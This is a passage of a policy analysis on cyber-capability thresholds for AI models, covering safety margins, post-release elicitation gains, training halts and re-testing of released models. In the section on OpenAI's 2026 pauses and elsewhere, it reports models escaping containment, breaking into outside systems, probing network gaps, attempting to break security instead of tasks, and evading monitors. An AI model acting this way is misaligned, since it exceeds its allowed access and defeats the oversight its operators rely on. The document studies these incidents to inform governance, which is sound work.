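An early attempt to put different improvements on a single scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and fine-tuning it on better data. Each technique raised the score on a different benchmark, and 10 points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with 10 points on a knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more training compute would have produced the same rise. They call the answer the *compute-equivalent gain*, and define it in four steps:

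1. Measure the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to match the second result.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

A compute-equivalent gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took results from other papers, so many of their estimates are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20.

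| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent that searches over possible solutions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
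| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific data | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| The same, plus a majority vote among many answers | Over 6 on science, over 2,000 on mathematics | About 10% | Over 16 on science, over 64 on mathematics |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | About 0.3% | 1 |

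Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so many more people could afford these improvements than could afford to train a large model. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the levels of ability known to be dangerous.

The same approach works for a rule based on training compute. If models become dangerous at training compute *C*_T, and later techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by *k*, the rule should take effect at *C*_T ÷ *k*. In logarithms, this is the same rule as before, with log *C* as the score and log *k* as the margin. If the danger level is 10²⁶ operations, a fivefold gain lowers the threshold to 2 × 10²⁵, and a twentyfold gain lowers it to 5 × 10²⁴.

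That second figure is half of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". In a 2025 statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led drafting of the EU's safety rules for such models warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They had drafted the rules with 5 to 15 companies in mind. A margin of 20 on a compute threshold could therefore stop a very large number of training runs, most of them harmless.

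The value of *k* also varies enormously between benchmarks, as the InstructGPT row shows, and none of the gains in the table come from hacking tests. It depends on the family and size of the models used for comparison, since step-by-step reasoning, for example, usually helps larger models more. The gains from several techniques can't safely be multiplied together either. In the table, the majority vote seems to add a factor of about 30 on mathematics but hardly anything on science, though these are ratios of rough estimates and lower bounds.

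The biggest problem with using the 2023 estimates to set a threshold now is that they measure each technique's gain over a model without it. Today's models already come with tool use, step-by-step reasoning and instruction training. If the danger level refers to models as companies now release them, dividing it by the old gains would count those improvements twice. The rule-maker needs the gain from future techniques, which the 2023 estimates can't provide.

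### What METR measured in 2024

In 2024, METR took a more direct approach by testing an agent on a fixed set of tasks while improving the agent in stages. METR wanted to estimate how large a safety margin should be. Its example protocol for testing dangerous abilities had recommended a margin, partly because thieves might steal a model's weights and improve the model.

The 195 tasks included programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. The base version of GPT-4, before any post-training, solved about 5 percent of them in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's later post-training raised this to about 30 percent. METR puts the gain at 26 points, which is about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then gave the agent better tools and prompts, and had it generate eight possible actions at each step and choose among them with a model trained on 8,947 human ratings.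 These changes raised the score only to 38 percent, and the 8-point difference was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. That is moderately good news for a halt, because the models in use when it begins will already have had such training. But the 8-point difference between the two scores could still reflect a real gain, even though it wasn't statistically significant. Each score was uncertain by about 6 points either way, so if the errors were independent, the true difference could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points. The top of that range matters more for setting a margin than the measured difference does.

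METR listed reasons its estimates could be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks of a difficulty that suited these agents, which tends to exaggerate differences, and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. But it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out several obvious techniques. The tasks also weren't chosen to measure dangerous abilities, and only two of them, with 2 percent of the total weight, were about cybersecurity.

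These measurements are now out of date. METR's agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but in AISI's recent tests cyber agents were still improving at 50 million. Later comparisons of scaffolds also found larger effects, at least where the first scaffold was poor.

Neither study has a direct successor that covers every kind of improvement. For cyber risk, testers now measure each improvement on hacking tasks, as in the token-budget curves from AISI and Irregular. The closest to a new common unit is the *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model's success rate falls to a set level, such as 50 percent. AISI found that larger token limits raise these estimates meaningfully. An evaluator could express a gain as the ratio of the horizon with the improvement to the horizon without it. If better tools raised a model's horizon from two hours to six, the ratio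 would be 3. This avoids guessing how much training compute would have had the same effect, but it relies on estimates of human working time and fails once the model can solve the longest tasks in the set.

### How current rules treat later gains

Companies and governments agree that a model's abilities may improve after it is tested, but few of their rules include a figure for the improvement. The main European rules are in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the table, *effective compute* means training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.

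| Rules | Size of margin | What leads to another test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No number | Signs of a material change, and a six-monthly review for the most capable models |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | A factor of 6 in effective compute | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| Anthropic's second version (2024) | No number, but informal forecasts of later gains | A fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation |
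| Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | An unstated "safety buffer" | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | An "appropriate" margin | Trigger points that the company chooses and justifies |

Anthropic's 2023 policy was unusual in giving its safety margin as a number, a factor of 6 in effective compute. Since the company tested after every fourfold rise, training could use up a factor of 4 before the next test, which left only a factor of 1.5 for anything the tests had missed. A single technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would have exceeded that, although testing every three months gave some protection. The 2024 version dropped the fixed buffer and listed cyber operations as a subject for further study, without a formal threshold. The third version, from February 2026, relies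 on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months.

Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", which a model should reach before the dangerous level. In the rule's notation, the alert threshold is *T* − *m*. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of the framework, and the company updated the page in April 2026. An alert threshold is easier to apply than a separate margin because the tester only has to compare one score with one number. But unless the company also publishes the danger level on the same scale, outsiders can't work out how large the margin is.

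OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold if the company can't rule it out. It first did this for cyber in February 2026, when the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as High without definitive evidence that it was. A few months earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but predicted that models would soon cross that threshold. The company had studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It picked one benchmark for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each. A model that falls short on any of them is probably not High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

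Passing the three tests is necessary for High but not sufficient, so the tests should give a somewhat early warning, though how early is unclear. The method also depends on thorough testing, because a model given too few tokens or a poor scaffold may fail a canary test it could otherwise pass, and the company would then wrongly rule out the higher level.

Small differences in scores may also decide a model's rating. GPT-5.2-Codex missed High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, it scored 87 percent and its successor scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, for 102 runs, so the gap is about three runs. If this test decided GPT-5.2-Codex's rating, chance could easily have changed that rating.

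OpenAI applied the same standard at the Critical level six months later. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The early decision gave the company 25 days to strengthen its safeguards. This is the best real example of a margin being useful, but it is a single case, and the uncertainty was about a model still in development. It doesn't show whether the "cannot rule out" standard would catch a finished model that improves a year later.

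OpenAI has other provisions for later gains. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, calls for "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example of treating a model as over the threshold when the company can't rule that out. OpenAI also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. Every six months, it decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

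OpenAI considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. The first exception is a problem for a fixed model, because nobody can tell without retesting it whether better scaffolds have raised its abilities. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, but it doesn't commit to a schedule. The review also covers only the most capable models, so a model like Heron could drop out of the review once stronger ones are on sale, even if it keeps improving.

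The EU Code comes closest to distinguishing gains that can be measured now from gains that must be forecast. Its Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation during testing and improvements after the assessment. The European Commission also lists the computing power available when a model runs as something companies should consider, and suggests it as a possible trigger for new tests. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. But each company chooses and justifies its own risk levels and margins, so two companies could follow the Code and reach different decisions about equally capable models.

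### Objections to margins

The most obvious drawback of a margin is false alarms. With *T* at 50 percent and a margin of 24 points, enough to cover the later gains of all five invented models, the rule would halt a model that scores 30 percent. That model would need to gain 20 points to cross the threshold. Only one of the five gained that much, so on this evidence the halt would be unnecessary four times out of five.

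GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating may have been a false alarm. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the outside testers found that the model did well on clearly defined tasks but completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios and was weak at long-term planning. They called the rating "a conservative deployment posture". A false alarm at High causes fairly little disruption because High requires extra safeguards, not a halt. A false alarm at Critical would cause much more. OpenAI reports that the stricter security it introduced in the summer of 2026 brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

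A rule can reduce this drawback by responding in two stages. When *S* + *m* first reaches *T*, the developer has a few weeks to run larger tests and has to restrict risky work in the meantime. It has to halt training only if those tests don't bring *S* + *m* back below *T*. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August was similar. Under such a rule, a company that tests thoroughly can use a smaller margin than one that tests poorly. If the margin were the same for both, a company could delay a halt by testing poorly, because fewer tokens and worse scaffolds produce a lower *S*.

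Another objection is that nobody can verify a forecast of what future scaffolds will add, so a company under commercial pressure could choose a low number and a regulator who wanted to stop a project could choose a high one. A fixed testing protocol removes part of the problem. The rule would specify the tasks, scaffolds, token budget, number of runs and permitted fine-tuning before the developer knows the results, and an outside organization would run the tests. Outsiders could then check the measured score *S*, though the margin *m* would still be a judgment. The protocol would also go out of date as scaffolds improve, so the evaluator should report a second score from the best set-up available and base the decision on whichever is higher.

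Margins also give rivals more to argue about, and their scores are already hard to compare because their scaffolds differ. In an agreement among states, each side could claim that the other's tests were too weak or that its own margin was too large. A company may feel that caution is pointless if its competitors ignore the same risks. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That provision covers safeguards rather than thresholds, but a margin would face the same competitive pressure.

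These disputes can arise even without a margin. Two states that agree on a threshold of 50 percent still have to agree on the token budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts. In AISI's illustration, the token budget alone changes the result by 25 points. A common protocol matters more for preventing disputes than the size of *m*. The parties could agree on *m* once, before anyone knows whose model it will affect.

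An expiry date makes the forecast easier to defend, because the forecast only has to cover the time until the next test. If a margin of 24 points covers a year and gains arrive steadily, 6 points are enough for three months. With *T* at 50 percent, a model that scores 40 would fail under a one-year certificate and pass under a three-month one. More frequent testing costs money but allows a smaller margin and causes fewer false alarms. However, gains may arrive in jumps, such as when somebody publishes a much better scaffold, so a release like that should also end the certificate early.

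Expiry only helps if someone can still restrict the model when a later test goes badly. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its margin has to cover any gains that might come for as long as people have a reason to use it. That could justify a much lower threshold for releasing weights than for selling access to the same model.

The margin should change as evidence comes in. Each time a certificate expires, the evaluator learns how much the model gained and can compare that with the forecast. If the rule was meant to fail for one model in ten and three in ten have gained more than their margins allowed, the margin is probably too small. If hardly any have come close, it can be reduced. The regulated company shouldn't make this adjustment alone, since it has an interest in a smaller margin. Publishing the forecasts in advance would let outsiders check them against the results, but no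 such record seems to exist yet for cyber thresholds.

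## Deciding what a training halt must cover, and what it still achieves

A margin helps set when a halt begins, but the rule must also define what has to stop. Training a new model is only one of several ways to raise hacking ability. A halt that covered all of them would stop much ordinary software work, and parts of the halt would be impossible to enforce.

### Five activities a halt could cover

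| Activity | What stopping it would prevent | Could an inspector see it? | What legitimate users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | New generations of models | Yes, large runs need thousands of chips | Stronger models for every purpose |
| Reinforcement learning | Better performance on long tasks | Partly, because it resembles heavy use | Better agents and better safety training |
| Fine-tuning | 11 points in Cyber-Zero, almost nothing for gpt-oss | Rarely, outside a developer's own service | Models adapted to their own work |
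| Scaffold research | About 21 points for GPT-5 on depthfirst's practice tasks | Hardly ever | Better coding and security agents |
| Large-scale use | Up to 59 percent more steps from ten times the tokens | Yes for hosted models, seldom for downloaded ones | Long jobs, including searches for flaws |

Large pre-training runs are the easiest to inspect. If an H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips about a month. A data center of that size draws more than 100 megawatts and is hard to hide.

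Reinforcement learning can also use many chips, but most of them may be running the model on practice tasks, which looks much like serving customers. An inspector could periodically take a cryptographic hash of the weights to check whether they had changed, but the developer could still train a copy that it never showed to the inspector.

A halt that covers only pre-training would allow developers to keep training the models they already have. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview may be an example of what such a halt would permit. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the later checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one, and completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

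Stopping all post-training would also stop the training that developers use to make models safer, which is a serious drawback. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol tried in 56 percent of runs to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes much of this improvement to training. A rule could exempt safety training, but an inspector would then have to check that a run described as safety training contained no hacking practice.

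Fine-tuning is much harder to detect. At the same assumed chip speed, one H100 could train Cyber-Zero's largest model in about three and a half days. A company that keeps its weights private can screen the data customers submit or refuse to offer fine-tuning, but many businesses fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

Scaffold research may need only a programmer and access to a model. Testers also do it to find out how capable a model is, so a complete ban would stop the tests that the rule-maker uses to judge whether a finished model has crossed the threshold. A rule could license some testers to continue and require them to keep their best scaffolds private, but this would not stop companies from improving the coding agents they sell.

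Scaffold research is also hard to separate from ordinary use. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the models built or repaired their own tools during the attack. If the operator saves those tools and gives them to the model on the next run, the scaffold has improved even though no engineer worked on it.

A halt could instead limit how many tokens each job may use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have cut off a typical run long before it succeeded. The cap would also cut off a company's long search for flaws in its own software. A company that hosts a model can enforce the cap, but a determined user could evade it by dividing a job among several accounts.

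### The argument that a halt achieves nothing

Halting work on Heron's successor didn't keep Heron from crossing the threshold. An attacker needs only one model that is good enough, and Heron was already on sale.

The halt might even speed up Heron's improvement. Researchers who can no longer train models may work on scaffolds and tools instead. Chips that would have trained the successor are freed to run existing models, which should make tokens cheaper. Defenders also don't get the stronger model, which could have found flaws that Heron misses.

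For the halt to achieve nothing, however, improvements to finished models would have to make up for all the progress it prevents. Let *a* be the number of points per year that new weights would add to the best available score. Let *e* be the number that better elicitation adds while training continues, and *e*′ the number it adds during a halt, when more people are working on it. If the rates stay constant and the gains add up, a halt of *t* years lowers the best score by

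(*a* + *e* − *e*′) × *t*

Suppose the best model is 20 points below the threshold, new weights would add 15 points a year, and better elicitation would add 5. Without a halt, a model crosses the threshold after one year. If the halt doubles the elicitation gain to 10 points a year, the existing model crosses after two years, which leaves an extra year to repair software. The halt would provide no extra time if the elicitation gain quadrupled to 20 points a year.

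The halt also limits how far models get beyond the threshold. After two years, Heron has just reached it, but without the halt the best model would be 20 points above it. Whether this matters depends on how harm rises with ability. If nearly all the danger begins at the threshold, the halt's main benefit is the year's delay. If a model 20 points higher could attack much better-protected targets, preventing its development is valuable even after Heron has crossed the threshold.

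Nobody has measured *e*′, because no halt has lasted long enough for people to change what they work on. But there are some measurements of what new models add, which can be compared with the gains from larger token budgets.

### What new models have added

Folkerts and colleagues tested models on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Allowing ten times as many tokens raised the average by at most 59 percent.

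The percentages make the case for a halt look stronger than it is, because GPT-4o started so low that Opus 4.6 completed almost six times as many steps. New models added 8.1 steps in 18 months, or about 0.45 a month. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times the tokens would add about 5.8 steps, which equals about 13 months of progress from new models at that pace. Anyone could get this gain right away by paying roughly $85 for an attempt of 100 million tokens.

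However, the larger budget only helps that much with a strong model. A 59 percent gain would have taken GPT-4o from 1.7 steps to 2.7. A halt in August 2024 would therefore have prevented most of the later progress on this range, including most of the benefit of larger budgets, unless someone had found a far better scaffold for GPT-4o.

Two tests of OpenAI's models from 2026 also show large differences between generations. The first four rows of the table come from FrontierCyber, which tests attacks on real software and hardware. The fifth comes from CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a whole attack and recover from its failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both sets of results, and AISI reports the last row.

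| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | Failed every attempt | Solved in all 11 completed runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra then solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, though a model with a true success rate of about 74 percent could still do that. The 11 successes for GPT-6 Astra also exclude runs that didn't finish. But luck can't plausibly explain the difference between Sol and the two newer models.

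Zero Energy was supposed to be difficult. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The model starts with no passwords and has to gain administrative control of the research section. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

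The test was still easier than an attack on a comparable real network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

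The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. These limits make it hard to say how often Astra would succeed against a real company. They matter less for comparing models, because AISI tested Sol on the same range, also with safeguards off, and Sol still failed.

None of these comparisons separates pre-training from post-training. A new generation usually differs in both, so the results support a halt that covers both but are little evidence about one that covers only pre-training. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed. The version number suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra may be GPT-6 Astra with further training, though product names are poor evidence. If it is, a ban on new pre-training alone would not have prevented the improvement.

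### Why a long halt is harder to judge

The tests on The Last Ones changed the model or the number of tokens while people were still putting a lot of effort into training. Neither these tests nor the Zero Energy results show what the same people might achieve by spending several years on scaffolds. AISI acknowledges that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the Zero Energy results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

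Scaffolds have sometimes added as much capability as a new generation of models. Incalmo raised Claude Sonnet 4's successful attacks from 3 to 37. A long halt would give other teams time to write similar attack software for other kinds of targets. These tools might also build on one another, because each team can reuse what earlier teams published.

But gains after training can also be small. METR's better tools and prompts added only 8 points in 2024, and models that are too weak gain little from elaborate scaffolds.

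The reply seems strong for a halt of a few months, because new weights have brought large gains and people would have little time to build much better scaffolds for the old ones. For a halt of several years, there is too little evidence to say how much of the prevented progress people would regain through elicitation.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the closest real case of a halt connected to a cyber threshold. The first followed a security failure in July 2026, when models in OpenAI's internal hacking tests, which ran with reduced safeguards, escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

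OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra. Afterwards, smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, but the largest planned run stayed on hold.

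The 7 August finding that Astra might be Critical didn't stop all work on the model either. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and some training and testing already met them. It moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. Four days later it declared that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest risk level. It released the model on 3 September, though at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. A halt intended to cap hacking ability would, above all, have stopped the run training Astra's successors. OpenAI's framework allowed that run because development can continue at Critical once the required safeguards are in place.

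A second pause followed a research model's escape on 20 September. While working on a research question, the model found a gap in the restrictions on its network access and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

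This pause covered more activities than the first one. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. This halted much of its own elicitation work on those models, as well as the tests that would have shown how capable they were. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It abandoned the run involved in the escape and planned to start a new one with better alignment training.

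While training was paused, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company was concerned about unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This decision was also based on the model's behavior, not on a stated capability limit.

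OpenAI then moved frontier training and testing offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

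In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical. So hacking ability had kept rising through two pauses. The pauses may well have made training safer, as intended, but they did not test whether a halt can hold ability down. OpenAI's August announcements did not limit customers' use of models already on sale, or scaffold work that met the new security rules. Both pauses were also too short for many researchers to switch from training to elicitation.

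The pauses do show that a company can stop individual runs at short notice and restart them selectively. But an order to stop is only useful if the shutdown works, and OpenAI's didn't on 20 September.

### How far proposed international halts would reach

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

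The separate limit on post-training closes part of the gap left by a ban on pre-training, because it can stop large reinforcement learning runs. But it will miss small runs that happen to work well. Cyber-Zero's fine-tuning, for example, added 11 points using less than 1/800 of the compute that the limit allows.

MIRI's draft would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This might cover some scaffold research, depending on how the parties interpreted it. Chip inspections would do little to enforce a ban on scaffold research, since writing a scaffold takes little computing. The draft also aims to preserve access to current AI applications, so people could keep using finished models, presumably with larger token budgets as prices fell.

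*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would allow development to continue unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development.

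This comes closer to a halt at a cyber threshold, because auditors could respond to what a model can do as well as how much computing went into it. They could treat reinforcement learning as part of developing a covered model. But a power to pause development doesn't obviously cover an outside company that writes a better scaffold for a model already on sale. The auditors would have to retest finished models and would need some power over how people use them.

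OpenAI has outlined a plan for "pacing the frontier" that combines collective action by leading companies with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it promised specific proposals soon, but the outline doesn't settle whether a slowdown would cover post-training or elicitation research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement would cover a large part of post-training, but it sets a condition for training and doesn't cap a model's capabilities.

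In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could in principle apply to a whole agent, so it would cover improvements from scaffolds and tokens as well as from training. Someone would still have to choose the tests, set the limit and decide who must act when a finished model exceeds it.

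Political support for any of these halts is uncertain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, have both called for a slowdown, but President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", even after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. Companies that slow down together also face legal risk. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's proposed slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

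The parties to an agreement could improve its coverage without banning every activity. They could add up the computing used in all later training of a model, so that a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a large run into many small ones. They could require a new test before anyone releases a changed checkpoint, whatever its name or training cost. Inspectors can't reliably control scaffolds and token budgets, so the parties could schedule repeated tests and agree in advance how to restrict a finished model that crosses the threshold.

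## Handling models that are already released when a halt begins

A repeated test is useful only if someone can act on a bad result. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and runs the model for its customers, so it can restrict or withdraw the model at any time. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, so the important decisions have to be made before release.

### Re-testing a closed model

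In a scheduled re-test, the tester runs the same weights with the best scaffold, tools and prompts available that day, on tasks close to the threshold. At the prices AISI reports, ten runs of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 cost only about $850. Engineers' time costs more, because someone has to adapt current scaffolds to an old model.

The tester also needs new tasks, since a model that already scores near the maximum can't show improvement. For this reason, OpenAI has stopped using its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, two tests by which it had judged the High level. On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, though recall of published flaws may have helped. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw described in the task, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version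 of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff.

The same method works for a fixed model, because its weights can't contain anything about flaws disclosed after its training. The tester has to block internet access, or the agent may look the flaws up. Scores on new tasks can't be compared directly with scores on old ones, so the tester should also run the model's release-day set-up on the new tasks. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better scaffold or from easier tasks.

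Some events should lead to a re-test before the scheduled date:

| Event | Why the last result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a much better scaffold or tool | Attackers can use it at once |
| Running the model becomes cheaper | The same money buys more tokens |
| The developer adds subagents or longer runs to its product | Every customer gets a stronger agent |
| The developer supplies a new checkpoint | The weights are different |
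| The model carries out a real attack that it failed in tests | The earlier score was too low |

The developer can use the token curve to work out the token price at which to re-test. Suppose a model passed its last test with *r* points to spare and gains *g* points for each tenfold increase in tokens. For a fixed budget, that margin is gone once the token price has fallen by a factor of 10^(*r*/*g*). With 6 points to spare and a gain of 18 points per tenfold increase, the factor is about 2.2, so the developer should re-test when the price halves.

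No developer appears to have raised a model's cyber rating after releasing it. OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical when it released the model. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI published better results for it only a month after its launch, but those results came from a newer checkpoint, not an unchanged model. The change of version also confused the public debate. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the earlier version, which was very close to GPT-5.5.

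The lack of a re-rating is weak evidence that finished models stay below their thresholds. Published tests rarely run an old model with a new scaffold, so a model could have crossed a threshold without anyone noticing.

### Restricting or withdrawing a closed model

When a re-test finds dangerous abilities, the developer can first limit who may use them. OpenAI did this with Astra, although it set the limits at release rather than after a re-test. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI updated Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for vetted security users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including requests that could serve either attack or defense.

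Heron's maker could add similar controls in response to a re-test. These controls would leave Heron just as capable, but fewer people could use it for attacks. Defenders who hadn't passed the vetting would lose useful help, and an attacker might still gain access by stealing a vetted user's account.

Monitoring helps to catch misuse by people who already have access. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". This system looks for the model acting against its instructions or its user's wishes, while other safeguards deal with malicious users. One known weakness is that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. During a halt, monitoring also lets the developer see how well the model performs with customers' own scaffolds, including ones that no outside tester has, and re-test the model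 when a scaffold does unexpectedly well.

If access controls and monitoring aren't enough, the developer can withdraw the model. Ordinarily it would move customers to a newer one, but the halt may mean there isn't one, in which case customers would be left with a weaker model. The developer could first try smaller steps, such as turning off subagents or limiting how long jobs can run.

Withdrawing one model also achieves little if a rival's model is about as capable. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, which had become the first model to complete it weeks earlier. An agreement among developers would therefore have to apply the same test and the same response to every model near the threshold. It should also name who can order a withdrawal, since a developer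 loses income by withdrawing its own model.

### Why open-weight models need the margin before release

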